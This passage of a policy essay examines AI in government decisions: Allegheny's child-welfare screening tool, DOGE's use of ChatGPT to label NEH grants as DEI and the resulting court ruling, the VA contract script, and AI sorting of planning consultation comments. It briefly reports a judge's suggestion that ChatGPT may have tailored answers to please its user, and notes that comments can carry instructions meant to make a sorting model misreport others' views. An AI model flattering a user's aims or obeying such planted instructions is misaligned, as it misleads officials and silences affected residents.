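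The auditors asked the county for comment in January and February 2023 but had received none by the time they published. The county's older page on the tool lists its replies to the Associated Press and to Virginia Eubanks, who criticised the tool in her book *Automating Inequality*, but no reply to this audit.

According to *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026), the county sought views before the launch at several meetings, six of them specifically about the project, and presenters assured residents that the tool used only data the county already owned. The outside participants named in the county's process evaluation included service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge, but not parents whom the agency had investigated. The assurance about data also did not settle whether a teenager's probation record should count against a younger sibling.

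The county's wording makes such a debate harder. The current version of Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes the score as the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years. But the model predicts removal by a court, which depends on what the agency does as well as what happens to the child. Harm and removal are related, and in Colorado higher scores were associated with more harm in hospital records. Still, a parent who reads that page will think the score measures the risk of harm directly, when it only approximates it.

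### What the family can find out

Suppose that the flag sends an investigator to the three children's home. Their mother can ask why, but the investigator can't tell her the score, because the county lets only the screening office see it. This rule helps keep the visit fair, since an investigator who knew that the family had scored 18 might expect to find abuse. But it also prevents the mother from learning that her eldest son's record helped cause the visit.

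If she did find out, she could do little. The ACLU's audit calls inputs of this kind "ever-in" variables because they record whether a person has ever been in the county jail or on juvenile probation, or was ever eligible for certain benefits. A night in jail counts even without a conviction. She could ask the county to correct a false record, but a true one stays with the family. Calvin Alexander in Louisiana was in a similar position, though he knew his score.

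A parent has the strongest protection at the most serious step, because the county can't take her children without a court order and she can dispute the evidence in court. But an investigation can itself be traumatic, and a mistake in her file would count again if someone reported the family a second time. Children in the Colorado trial had 2.2 referrals on average in 17 months.

European law might not help her much either. Allegheny's staff reject about 39% of high-risk flags, so it would be harder to argue that the score is itself the decision, as in *SCHUFA*.

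The county can't warn her before the visit, since a warning would also reach parents who have something to hide. After the investigation closes, it could tell her whether the default applied and which records raised the score. That would let her correct errors without influencing the investigator.

A right to contest decisions would not help a child whom the agency wrongly left at home. In Colorado, families often don't learn that anyone reported them, so nobody can complain. Only checks such as the researchers' comparison with hospital records can find those mistakes.

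### Places that have dropped or adopted such tools

By 2021, agencies in at least 11 US states were using predictive tools in child welfare and at least 26 states had considered them, according to the ACLU's audit. Allegheny still uses its tool. Defector's *New York’s Use Of AI For Family Policing* (2026) places the city's use of AI in child protection in the context of three decades of its politics. Critics call the child welfare system "family policing".

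Focal News' *Indiana DCS Launches Pilot to Match Foster Children Using Algorithm* reported on 1 December 2026 that Indiana had begun a three-year, $600,000 federally funded pilot to match foster children with families, probably using AI. Matching is a separate decision from screening hotline calls. The White House memorandum on high-impact AI covers federal agencies' own tools, so it doesn't govern a county that scores calls to its hotline.

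Oregon dropped its screening tool in 2022. California's social services department abandoned one during development, according to NCCPR (2022), an advocacy group that campaigns against needless removals of children. The department had concluded that the algorithm overlooked real threats to children and risked worsening racial bias. Those are good reasons to reject a particular tool, but screeners still have to make decisions without one, and Allegheny's screeners had a racial gap of 10.9 points before they saw a score. To learn whether children are safer without the tool, Oregon would have to link its screening decisions to hospital records, as the researchers did in Colorado.

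## Budgets and grants: who answers for a list made by AI

Allegheny's screeners can reject a high-risk flag if a supervisor agrees. In the spring of 2025, the head of an American federal agency tried to reject part of a list that AI had helped make. The people who had made the list overruled him and sent out the letters under his name.

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) funds research, books, museums and archives. Over three days in April 2025, more than 1,400 grantees learned that their grants, worth over $100 million in total, had been terminated. Staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a unit that President Trump had created that January, had drawn up the list. Scholarly associations, an authors' guild and several writers sued. In May 2026, federal judge Colleen McMahon ruled for them in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the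 Humanities*. Her 143-page opinion traces the list from the first keyword search to the typed signature.

### How the endowment used to choose

In 1965, Congress wrote into law how the NEH chooses grants. Panels of experts read the applications, and staff add their own recommendations. The National Council on the Humanities then advises the chair, who decides. The president appoints the council's 26 private members for their knowledge of the field. Except for small grants, the chair normally can't approve or refuse an application before hearing from the council, though its advice isn't binding.

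Adam Wolfson, who has twice led the agency as acting chair, testified that chairs accepted the council's recommendations more than 90% of the time because they trusted the peer review. Congress had chosen their advisers, the experts had read the applications, and a chair who disagreed could refuse a grant and the refusal would stand. The low override rate alone therefore doesn't show that the chairs were rubber stamps.

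The agency rarely terminated a grant after awarding it. Wolfson could remember only "a couple" of terminations in about two decades there, and the examples he recalled involved grantees who had broken the terms of the grant.

### A question with an undefined word in it

In January 2025, the president ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), as far as the law allowed. A further order in February gave agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants in consultation with DOGE. NEH staff went through every grant awarded since President Biden took office and rated its connection to the forbidden subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable.

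Two DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, met the agency's leaders on 12 March. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government or handled grants before. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants", "equality" and "gay", and had sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

Fox then gave ChatGPT the short description of each grant that NEH staff had rated "not applicable" and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with yes or no and give a reason, all in under 120 characters. Fox didn't define DEI, and he testified that he didn't know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh opened any of the applications.

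ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry lobbied American cities, the restoration of Albany's oldest Dutch colonial house, and a project to digitise radio recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra. It also answered yes for a discussion series on Chinese American veterans, but no for a reading programme for veterans and others in West Texas, on the grounds that the programme "focuses on veterans".

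McMahon thought ChatGPT might have inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants, and supplied them to satisfy him. That is possible, but nobody tested it, and the wording of the question explains a lot by itself, because most work in the humanities relates "at all" to somebody's culture or identity. Staff who knew the field had rated these same files on a graded scale and found no connection.

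Fox pasted the answers into his spreadsheets in a column headed "DEI Rationale". DOGE ended 1,057 grants because of the DEI label. It ended most of the others simply because they dated from the Biden years. It spared only about 40 grants from that period, mainly for archival projects such as the papers of George Washington.

### The chairman's objection

As acting chairman, Michael McDonald was the person Congress had put in charge of the grants. Fox sent him the list and the reasons, but nobody told him that ChatGPT had written them. McDonald later testified that he didn't consider AI a suitable tool for the job.

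On 1 April he nevertheless wrote to Fox that, according to the rationales themselves, some projects had nothing to do with DEI, and that DOGE should let them continue. He conceded that "it's your decision", and Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. The day before he wrote, Fox had told him that they were "getting pressure from the top". Cavanaugh testified that no such pressure had come from the White House and that the line was a tactic to hurry him.

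Fox drafted the termination notices and sent them from an address outside the agency. DOGE staff typed "/s/ Michael McDonald" at the bottom.

The officer who refused Mr Hale's ramp lost real authority because she didn't know what was in the file. McDonald knew enough to object and had the legal right to refuse, but he still didn't get his way. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior who knows the options does get her way, but they assume that whoever holds formal authority will use it. Better summaries and more time would not have saved the grants, because McDonald had already accepted that somebody else was in charge.

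The letters gave other reasons. One version told grantees that their projects no longer served the agency's priorities and that they had materially failed to comply with the grant terms. Nobody had checked whether any grantee had complied. The letter mentioned neither DEI nor ChatGPT, so a grantee who wanted to dispute the real reason could not have learned it there.

### Twenty-seven documents

A court reviewing an agency's decision usually works from the "administrative record", the material that the decision-makers considered. The government first produced 27 documents and said the record was complete. The documents didn't show who had chosen the grants or by what criteria, and they contained nothing about keyword searches or AI.

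The grantees asked for more documents and complained that the government was refusing to search DOGE's files at all, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*. In December 2025, McMahon ordered the government to produce the missing material. In February 2026, with documents still outstanding, she wrote, "Produce the documents now." The government eventually handed over about 3,700 more, which, together with the testimony, revealed the question put to ChatGPT and its answers.

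In July 2025, before any of this came out, McMahon found that the grantees would probably win on free speech but had not shown they were likely to win on their claim that DOGE had acted without legal authority. Ten months later she ruled for them on the authority claim without a trial. The statute had not changed, but she could now see how DOGE and the chairman had dealt with each other.

American judges are reluctant to ask officials how they reached a decision, as the *Morgan* cases show. McMahon relied on a later ruling, the Supreme Court's 2019 decision on the US census, which held that an agency must give its genuine reasons. If the record leaves out the real reasons for a decision, the court can look beyond the record.

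Some evidence could not be recovered. McDonald had set his messages to delete themselves after a few days on Signal, a private messaging app. Cavanaugh used the same app to send DOGE's leaders weekly "deletions scorecards". McMahon declined to punish the government for the lost messages, because the grantees had won without them and had not proved that anyone meant to keep evidence from the court.

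Future cases may not go so well for the people affected. These grantees had the support of national associations and experienced lawyers, and they still needed most of a year to obtain the spreadsheets. A museum acting alone would probably have had only the letter cancelling its grant.

### What the judge decided

McMahon ruled against the government on three grounds. They depend to different degrees on the question of who really decided:

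| Ground | What McMahon found | If McDonald had really chosen the grants himself |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No legal authority | DOGE staff made decisions that Congress had entrusted to the chair | This objection to DOGE would fall away |
| First Amendment (free speech) | The government ended grants because of the views it saw in them and their link to the Biden administration | The violation would remain |
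| Equal protection | The government sorted grants by race, ethnicity, religion, sex and similar traits | The violation would remain |

The government had weakened its own position on authority by telling the Supreme Court in another case that DOGE's role was "purely advisory". McDonald testified that he had been "the final decider", but he couldn't explain why some grants survived and similar ones didn't. McMahon called his name on the letters a "fig leaf". She also doubted that the statute would let even a real chairman cancel grants wholesale because a new administration disliked them.

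On free speech, the government can choose its message when it speaks for itself, but McMahon held that NEH grants support the speech of the scholars who receive them. Officials therefore may not withdraw a grant because they dislike its viewpoint. The accuracy of ChatGPT's label made no difference, so a museum that lost its money because somebody wrongly thought its whaling exhibition promoted DEI had the same claim as a historian of the civil rights movement.

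In the United States, the government may sort people by race only if it has a compelling reason and does so no more than necessary. Here, it didn't come close to showing either. Fox agreed with ChatGPT's classification of a documentary about an 1873 massacre of Black Americans in Colfax, Louisiana, as DEI, explaining that it focused "on a singular race". McMahon held that the terminations would fail even the lenient test that courts apply to ordinary policy choices.

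McMahon left undecided the claim that would matter most in ordinary cases of careless AI use. American agencies may not act in an "arbitrary and capricious" way, which covers decisions that ignore important facts or make no sense. The grantees had also argued that the government broke this rule, but in 2025 the Supreme Court issued emergency orders suggesting that such claims about grants might belong in a different court, so she decided the case on the other grounds. The ruling therefore doesn't establish that an official breaks the law by trusting a bad AI summary.

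The order declares the terminations unlawful and forbids the government to enforce them or repeat them on similar grounds. It doesn't ban AI advice or mention AI at all. The NEH may still end a grant for a lawful reason specific to that grant. The order also doesn't require the agency to pay anyone immediately, so some grantees may need a second lawsuit to get their money.

### Blaming ChatGPT

The government argued that any sorting of the grants by viewpoint was done by ChatGPT. McMahon compared this argument to the excuse of Geraldine, the comedian Flip Wilson's character, who blamed the devil for whatever she did. McMahon called ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument", since DOGE had picked the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. The government could not point to one case in which Fox had read an answer, disagreed with it and kept the grant.

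McMahon concluded from this that whenever officials adopt AI classifications as part of an official action, the classifications are the government's own under the Constitution. Under this rule, a government lawyer can't create one of Schmitz and Bryson's "ethics sinks" by blaming the software.

But the case was an easy one for the rule, because the question asked for disfavoured subjects and Fox defended the answers under oath. Suppose an official had instead asked a model which grants were behind schedule, and the model had marked down projects on Black history. The list would contain only names and dates, with no sign of the bias. Under American law, people who challenge a policy that is neutral on its face generally have to prove a discriminatory purpose, and an official who hadn't noticed the pattern would have none. Proving that the list was the government's own would therefore do little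 to help the grantees.

In line with Samaha's warning, the short explanations in the "DEI Rationale" column made a crude list look considered. But in hundreds of rows they also recorded that a project's focus on Black, Jewish or Chinese American people had counted against its author. If Fox had asked only for a yes or a no, the grantees would have had much less evidence to show the judge.

ChatGPT was not essential to the violations, since Fox's keyword searches had the same faults before he used it. But it let two people who knew nothing about the humanities attach a specific reason to each of more than a thousand projects within weeks. A person writing those reasons by hand would have had to read at least the project descriptions, and might have hesitated over the one for the Boston Pops.

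The Constitutional Accountability Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, a legal advocacy group's account current in mid-November 2026, says that the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit is considering whether the terminations violated equal protection. The government's threshold argument was that grants are contracts, so disputes about them belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which handles money claims against the United States. McMahon rejected it, but the Supreme Court's emergency orders give it some support. McDonald's claim that he made the final decisions could also cause difficulty on appeal, because a judge may skip a trial only when no important fact is genuinely in dispute. McMahon thought that McDonald's emails contradicted him too plainly for a trial to be worthwhile, which seems right.

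### Contracts marked "munchable"

The February order also covered the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and pays benefits for veterans. ProPublica, which also investigated Louisiana's parole scores, obtained the code that DOGE used there and reported on it in June 2025. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer working for DOGE, had written a script that used a language model to judge from the text of contracts, in effect, whether the department could do without them. The script marked more than 2,000 contracts as "munchable", meaning dispensable.

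The script made basic mistakes. It gave the model only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, about 2,500 words, so the model often assessed a contract from its opening pages alone. It valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. It also used the model to assess whether the department's own staff could take over the work, without providing any information about those staff. Lavingia used cheap models that were already out of date. A current one would probably read the values correctly, but without staffing information it still couldn't identify which hospital had a technician to spare.

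Lavingia admitted that the code had made mistakes and said he would never advise anyone to run it and simply follow its output. Other people were supposed to check every contract it marked. The department's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, likewise said that VA employees, including contracting specialists and senior staff, reviewed contracts several times before cancelling any. He called the exercise a "commonsense precedent".

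The defence could be true. If a proper check takes an hour, 2,000 contracts need 2,000 hours, or about a month's work for twelve people. That would just fit into the 30 days the president allowed for the whole review, provided the department assigned the people and they started at once. Lavingia thought nobody could have examined all of the department's contracts by hand in that time, which is why he wrote the script.

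The published figures don't show how many of the script's flags reviewers rejected. The department said that it had cancelled nearly 600 contracts, but some of those were contracts the script had not marked, so the total can't be compared with the 2,000 flags to work out a rejection rate. ProPublica matched about two dozen cancellations to the list, including a contract to maintain a gene-sequencing machine used in cancer research. The true number may be higher, because the department had not said which contracts it had ended.

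Outsiders therefore know different parts of the two cases: how people behaved at the NEH, through a court order, and how the software behaved at the VA, through a leak. The leak did not reveal whether a VA reviewer saw the whole contract, knew that the dollar values were unreliable, or could keep a contract without facing resistance. The department's defence depends on those facts, and neither the code nor a statement that humans took the final decision establishes them.

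### A budget list that residents can recount

Software can also draw up a spending list that people can check. Some cities use participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend part of the budget. The usual method funds the projects with the most votes until the money runs out. Peters, Pierczyński and Skowron (2021) developed an alternative, the Method of Equal Shares, in *Proportional Participatory Budgeting with Additive Utilities*. The Polish town of Wieliczka and the Swiss city of Aarau used it in 2023.

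The Method of Equal Shares gives every voter an equal part of the budget. A project wins only if the people who voted for it can pay for it out of their parts, and the software starts with the projects that give voters the most for their money. Suppose a town has €100,000 and 1,000 voters, so each voter controls €100, and every project costs €20,000. The 600 voters in the north all support the same five northern projects, and the 400 in the south all support two southern ones.

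Under the usual method, the five northern projects have 600 votes each and take the whole budget. Under Equal Shares, a northern project costs each supporter €33.33, so northern voters can afford three, while a southern project costs each supporter €50, so southern voters can afford both of theirs. This also spends the whole budget, but the south gets two projects instead of none.

Equal Shares is a counting rule, much simpler than a language model. It gives better reasons for its results than the "DEI Rationale" column did, because anyone with the ballots can rerun the count, get the same list, and see that a losing project's supporters could not cover its cost. In *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens*, Yang, Hausladen and colleagues (2024) asked people to vote on an imaginary city budget, and the participants judged Equal Shares fairer than the usual method. The study is evidence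 of how voters see the rule, but it doesn't show that towns using it spend their money better.

A town can also adopt the rule before anyone votes, so nobody has to work out afterwards who made the list. But the rule doesn't determine what goes on the ballot. Officials normally decide which residents' ideas are legal and affordable enough to go to a vote. If a town gave that job to a language model, the votes could be counted fairly on a shortlist that no one had examined.

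## Planning and public comment: whether people are still heard

Residents who vote on a city budget can see whether their project won, but planning law usually gives them the weaker right to comment on what somebody else wants to build. A comment can affect the result only if an official notices its content, and councils have begun to use AI for part of the reading.

### From application to decision

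In England, someone who wants to build a block of flats or a large extension applies to the local council. The council publicises the application and invites comments from neighbours and bodies such as the highways authority. A planning officer compares the proposal with local and national policy and writes a report that recommends approval or refusal. A committee of elected councillors then votes on it or, far more often, an officer decides under powers the council has delegated. Similarly, in many American cities, professional staff write the report and an appointed board votes.

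By law, officials should judge objections by whether they raise a relevant planning issue, such as road safety or loss of light, rather than by how many there are. Objections about falling house prices should count for nothing, however many people send them, but a single letter about a blocked fire route could be decisive.

Planning officers had great influence long before they had AI. They decide more than nine in ten English applications, and the national statistics don't record how often committees follow their advice on the rest. In 2018 the planning consultancy Lichfields examined developers' appeals against councils' refusals of larger housing schemes. Government inspectors allowed 65% of the appeals where councillors had gone against their officers' advice to approve, and 40% where councillors had followed advice to refuse. Developers choose which refusals to appeal, so these figures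 don't describe all refusals, but they suggest that councillors often overrule their officers for reasons too weak to justify refusal.

Planning committees depend on officers' reports, so judges take errors in them seriously. Local Government Lawyer's *High Court quashes planning permission for 132-flat scheme over misleading officers' report* describes one such case. A mistake that an AI tool introduces into a report could also lead a court to quash a permission.

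Committees will see fewer reports because regulations that ministers laid before Parliament in June 2026 send more small applications, such as larger home extensions, to officers. Councillors complain that unelected officers will now make almost all decisions, according to Black Country Radio's *Inspectors' decisions may be clues for new planning regulations*. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, wants ministers to review the rules a year earlier than planned, as Eichler (2026) reports in *LGA urges earlier review of planning rules over democratic concerns*. The government is trialling AI on the same kind of small application, so AI advice is being introduced just as more of these decisions move from committees to officers.

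### Where the tools come in

| Tool | What it works on | What the official gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extract | Old planning documents and maps | Data on which rules apply where |
| eCheck and CivCheck, in US cities | Building designs | A list of likely breaches of the code |
| PlanAssist | Applications to alter a home | A summary, an initial assessment and the start of a report |
| Consult, PlanAI and the Consultation Analysis Tool | Public comments | A list of themes, with the comments under each |

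The AI tool Extract has been open to every English council since June 2026. It turns decades-old papers, some with handwritten notes, into digital records of protected trees, conservation areas and other planning restrictions. The UK government expects it to save the average council about 255 hours of work (*AI tool to slash planning decision times*). An officer can check its output against the original map, so the output is hard, or verifiable, information in Aghion and Tirole's sense. But nobody will look for a protected tree that Extract failed to copy, and every later tool that uses the data will repeat the omission.

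American cities have mostly used AI at the building permit stage. Los Angeles began offering Archistar's eCheck in 2025 to people rebuilding after that January's fires, and Honolulu uses CivCheck. Both tools compare drawings with written codes. Building permits involve little discretion and usually no public comment, so these tools raise few questions about participation.

The British trial gives AI a larger role in the decision. In May 2026 Barnet, Camden and Dorset councils began testing a prototype that sorts householder applications, summarises them and gives the officer an initial assessment. Ministers want to cut the usual decision time from eight weeks to four and offer the tool nationally from 2027. They promise that a qualified officer will review and approve every assessment. Google DeepMind, which helped to build the prototype, now appears to call it PlanAssist. Larter and Thacker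 (2026), in *Speeding up planning decisions with AI*, report savings of up to 58% in assessment time, and GadgetBond's *UK rolls out Google DeepMind's PlanAssist AI for housing decisions* (2026) reports that 12 more councils will get the tool.

A 58% saving would cut a two-hour assessment to about 50 minutes. Nobody loses if the other 70 minutes were spent copying policy extracts into a template, but the neighbours do if they were spent reading their letters. Suppose Mr Hale gives up on the grant, pays for the ramp himself and needs planning permission, and his neighbour writes that the ramp would block the only path to her back door. The time saved would be the same whether or not the officer's summary mentioned the path. To find out whether such objections were being missed, a council would have to compare the summaries with the letters, count how often officers departed from the assessment,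 and record why.

### Sorting comments into themes

Consult, built by a government team called the Incubator for AI, works on national consultations, which can attract more than 100,000 responses. DSIT's *Consult*, the public record that the UK's technology department published in May 2025, describes the steps:

1. A language model judges whether each response agrees with the proposal.
2. It suggests topics from batches of responses.
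3. It merges similar topics into a shorter list.
4. It rewrites the topics in neutral language.
5. It assigns topics from the final list to each response.

Officials review the list before the last step and can change it. Any point missing from the list by then can only be put in a category such as "Other". The same record acknowledges legal concerns about whether responses would still be "appropriately read and considered". English courts require public bodies to take consultation results conscientiously into account.

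Such tools are usually scored with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely a tool's themes for each response match a person's. If the person ticks themes A and C and the tool ticks only A, the tool has found half the right themes and added no wrong ones, so it scores 0.67.

*Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) reports the first live test, on the regulation of non-surgical cosmetic procedures in Scotland. The tool's average score was 0.76, and reviewers left the themes unchanged for 60% of responses. It was much worse at detecting points missing from the list of themes, using "Other" 47 times where reviewers used it 793 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed the label "No reason given" because they had found a reason that the tool missed.

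Reviewers caused some of the gap themselves, sometimes choosing "Other" by mistake or as a label for general hostility. Looking back, they also thought most of the missing points had been on the tool's first, longer list. This suggests that the model had read those points correctly and that they were lost when the tool and the officials shortened the list. This is easier to fix than a failure to understand, because officials could keep the long list.

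Later tests gave higher scores. In one, 125 reviewers checked 87,738 responses to a consultation on disability benefits. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) concludes that Consult agreed with reviewers more than they agreed with each other, with scores of 0.816 and 0.710 respectively. It also reports almost no difference between disabled and other respondents.

The test's design favours that result. Reviewers started from the themes that Consult had already ticked and corrected them, so a reviewer could differ from Consult only where that reviewer made a correction, while two reviewers could differ where either of them did. Reviewers left 73% of responses unchanged. If two reviewers each did so independently, both would leave the same response unchanged only 53% of the time.

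*Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency*, a UK government press release about a review of the water industry, similarly reports that Consult agreed with at least one of two expert groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. Matching either of two answers is easier than matching one. If a third group of people agreed with each of the others 55% of the time, and those agreements were independent, it would match at least one of them about 80% of the time. The F1 scores from the same exercise are fairer evidence, and they are still slightly higher for Consult, at 0.79 and 0.82 against 0.74 between the two groups.

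The Department for Transport tested its Consultation Analysis Tool in two ways. When people and the tool worked separately, the tool scored 0.75 for assigning themes. When reviewers corrected the tool's work, it scored 0.93. The department's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) acknowledges that seeing the tool's answer first may have influenced the reviewers. The two tests used different consultations, so this influence may not explain the whole gap, but 0.75 is the better guide to what the tool does by itself. That score is still respectable, since on most of the questions where the researchers could compare the two kinds of agreement, the tool agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other.

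These tools save a lot of time. Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to the water review in about two hours for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results. If each check took 23 seconds, as was typical in the Scottish test, 22 hours would cover about 3,400 responses, or 7%. The team also read stakeholders' responses in detail by hand. That is sensible if organisations send long technical submissions, but it means that people read any unusual point an organisation made, while a resident making the same point relied on the theme list to capture it.

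Some councils use PlanAI, which the planning service for Greater Cambridge developed with the University of Liverpool, to summarise comments on local plans, the documents that set out where building may happen. In its first trial, it cut 18.5 hours of analysis to about 16 minutes. *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026), by the housing ministry's technology team, MHCLG Digital, reports that some councils also needed two to three weeks to redact responses, prepare data and rerun the tool, and that officers in Greenwich found comments filed under the wrong policy. MHCLG Digital calls the output impartial because it gives no advice and no weight to any view. But a report that lists parking first and leaves out the fire route gives parking more prominence.

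### Three comments in a thousand

Suppose a developer applies to build 200 flats and residents send 1,000 comments. Of these, 997 are about traffic, height, parking and school places. The other three point out that the access road crosses a strip of land whose owner the developer never notified. English law requires that notice, and if the council granted permission anyway, a court could quash it.

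A good sorting tool could fail here and still score very well on every measure described above. If it sorts the 997 perfectly and puts the three under "traffic", its average F1 score is at least 0.997. The theme rankings don't change either. When the Incubator for AI checked rankings in the benefits consultation, it left out themes that fewer than 5% of responses mentioned. Here, that would exclude any theme with fewer than 50 comments.

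Having a person check a sample probably wouldn't help. The Department for Transport gives reviewers a calculator for working out how many responses to read. In its example, a reviewer who reads 120 of 5,000 responses can be 95% confident of seeing all 15 themes, each of which appears in at least 5% of the responses. An officer who read 120 of these 1,000 comments at random would have a 32% chance of seeing at least one of the three. To be 95% sure of seeing one, she would have to read about 630.

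To address this problem, the department designed its tool to also search every response for "golden insights", rare points that may matter a great deal to policy. In live use, 90% of the 749 rare points on the final lists came from the tool. However, reviewers made those lists by editing the tool's lists, so the figures wouldn't include a point that both the tool and the sample missed. In the blind test, which didn't separate rare themes from common ones, the tool found 124 of the 165 themes that people had found.

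People working by hand may also miss the strip of land. Researchers often build their list of themes from 100 to 200 responses, and some departments analyse only a sample of the responses to very large consultations. An officer who read all 1,000 comments at a minute each would need almost 17 hours, but she would very likely notice three people saying that the application was unlawful.

A council can get most of that benefit by having the software check whether each comment alleges a factual mistake or a breach of the law, as well as identifying its topic. The transport department's tool already has an optional step that flags chosen kinds of response, such as those showing technical expertise. If the software flagged the three and, by mistake, 50 others, an officer could read all 53 at two minutes each in under two hours.

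Summaries written by language models can also underrepresent minority opinions. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) asked people whether they thought their own opinion was a minority one, then had models summarise 1,000 opinions at a time. Every model represented the self-described minority opinions less well than the rest.

### American rules and the duty to answer

When an American federal agency takes comments on a proposed regulation, it must consider and respond to the significant ones, as the Supreme Court said in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015). A comment is significant if it raises a point that would, if correct, call for a change in the rule, regardless of how many people submit it.

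Missing a point raised in public comments can have severe consequences. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court suspended a national plan to reduce air pollution while litigation over it continued. Commenters had asked whether the plan still made sense if some states dropped out, and five justices thought the Environmental Protection Agency had probably not given a reasoned answer. Nobody blamed software, but the case shows that a plan can be suspended over a question that few people would have put on a list of common themes.

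Agencies have also begun to use AI to write rules or find rules to repeal. The Washington Post reported in July 2025 on a DOGE tool for selecting regulations to cut, which the housing department had already used on more than 1,000 sections of its rules. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. A presenter had told staff that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the writing, and the department's top lawyer said he wanted rules that were "good enough". By July 2026, critics worried that AI would make agency decisions harder to explain and defend (Newhouse, 2026, *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*).

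Drafting a rule with AI need not harm participation, since the public has always commented on text drafted by an agency's lawyers. The risk grows if one model drafts the rule, sorts the comments and writes the replies. Like the officer in Mr Hale's city, the official then sees only material that the model produced. The reply to a decisive comment could read well without addressing it, and a court might be the first to notice.

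*DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark for AI feedback on proposed American rules, provides some evidence about what a model would tend to overlook. It compared the points that models make with those that people make. About 60% of the models' claims concerned procedure, against 16% of people's, and claims from personal experience made up only 0.8% of the models' output. *DOCKET* infers that a tool summarising a hundred thousand comments might give the agency the points a typical lawyer would have made, which the agency already knew.

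That finding is about models that write comments, and a model that sorts other people's comments may have a different bias. If the bias carries over, it would help the three residents who know about the strip of land. It would hurt a mother who writes that her son has twice nearly been hit by a lorry at the site entrance, because her letter cites no rule.

### Objections that AI writes

Residents can use AI too. Objector, a British service that The Guardian described in November 2025, scans a planning application for grounds to object, ranks them and writes an objection letter. A planning lawyer told the paper that he had seen AI-written objections that cited cases and appeals that didn't exist.

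People faked public comments on a huge scale before language models could write convincingly. New York's attorney general found in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 American internet rule were fake, and that a single college student had submitted more than seven million of them. In 2019 a student named Max Weiss sent 1,001 machine-written comments to a federal website about Idaho's Medicaid programme, more than half of all the comments it received. He told the agency so that it could ignore them. People he later tested couldn't tell them from real ones. Models have improved enormously since then, and nobody should expect an officer to recognise machine-written comments by reading them.

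Neither planning law nor American rulemaking counts votes, so sending more letters doesn't outvote anyone, but it does take up officials' attention. If the 1,000 comments about the flats became 10,000, and the three about the strip of land stayed at three, an officer who read 120 at random would have less than a 4% chance of seeing any of the three. More comments also give the council a stronger reason to let software read them first. A response can then include instructions intended to make the model misreport what everybody else said, a problem the Department for Transport has started to test for.

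But the letters from Objector may also be good. A resident who can't afford a planning consultant can use it to find the relevant policy and put her case in terms that an officer must address. Without Objector, the three people in the example might never have known about the notice rule. A council that discarded everything that looked machine-written would ignore these residents, and probably also many people who write formally or in a second language. It makes more sense for the council to group near-identical letters, read one from each group, and check the facts in it, whether a person or an AI wrote them.

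### What people will accept

The German communication researchers Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich ran an early experiment on this in 2020. Their 572 participants read that politicians, an AI system, or politicians and AI together would make decisions about the European Union's budget. They rated the arrangement on Schmidt's three sources of legitimacy: participation, procedure and results. Participants saw politicians deciding alone as the most open to citizens. On procedure and results, they rated politicians working with AI no worse than politicians alone. They tended to see AI deciding alone as illegitimate.

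Later studies have also mostly found that people want a human in the process. In 2023 Laszlo Horvath and colleagues asked people in Britain about AI that processes visas and parking permits. More human involvement generally raised acceptance, as did accuracy, transparency and a right of appeal. For parking permits, though, people preferred limited human input to wide discretion. In 2025 Alexander Wuttke, Adrian Rauchfleisch and Andreas Jungherr tested how people responded to descriptions of AI in tax, welfare and policing. Mentioning efficiency gains increased trust in the institution but reduced people's sense of control. Both fell sharply once the description made clear that the AI would be hard to understand, challenge or remove. In another experiment, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found that Germans were less willing to join a public discussion if AI would run it, so the prospect of AI can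 reduce participation before a discussion begins.

The Department for Transport's research from 2023 found the public generally comfortable with AI analysis of consultations, partly because people would still write the government's response. An official survey a year later found that only 30% of adults would trust the government to use AI for some of its tasks. People can easily be comfortable with one described use of AI and still distrust the government that would use it.

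None of this can show that a procedure is justified, because residents can trust a bad tool or distrust a good one. Starke and Lünich's participants judged a description of politicians working with AI, and could not know whether the politicians would read anything before deciding. The officer who refused Mr Hale also fits that description. Even if 90% of residents approved of a council whose software sorts comments while an officer decides, the owner of the strip of land would still have a sound complaint if nobody read the three comments about it.

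Surveys are better evidence of what would make people stop taking part, and a council can act on that evidence. When Greater Cambridge let people opt out of AI summaries in its latest local plan consultation, about 5% did, and officers analysed those responses by hand. The planning teams thought this was the right balance. The other 95% may have been content with AI summaries, or may not have noticed the option. A resident who had spotted a legal defect would have been wise to opt out.

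## Procedures that keep the official's authority real

Unlike residents of Greater Cambridge, who could opt out of AI summaries, the officer who refused Mr Hale couldn't opt out of the tool her city had bought. The city could still change how she works with it. Researchers and campaigners tend to propose the same few measures for doing this, and the evidence for them ranges from randomised experiments to common sense.

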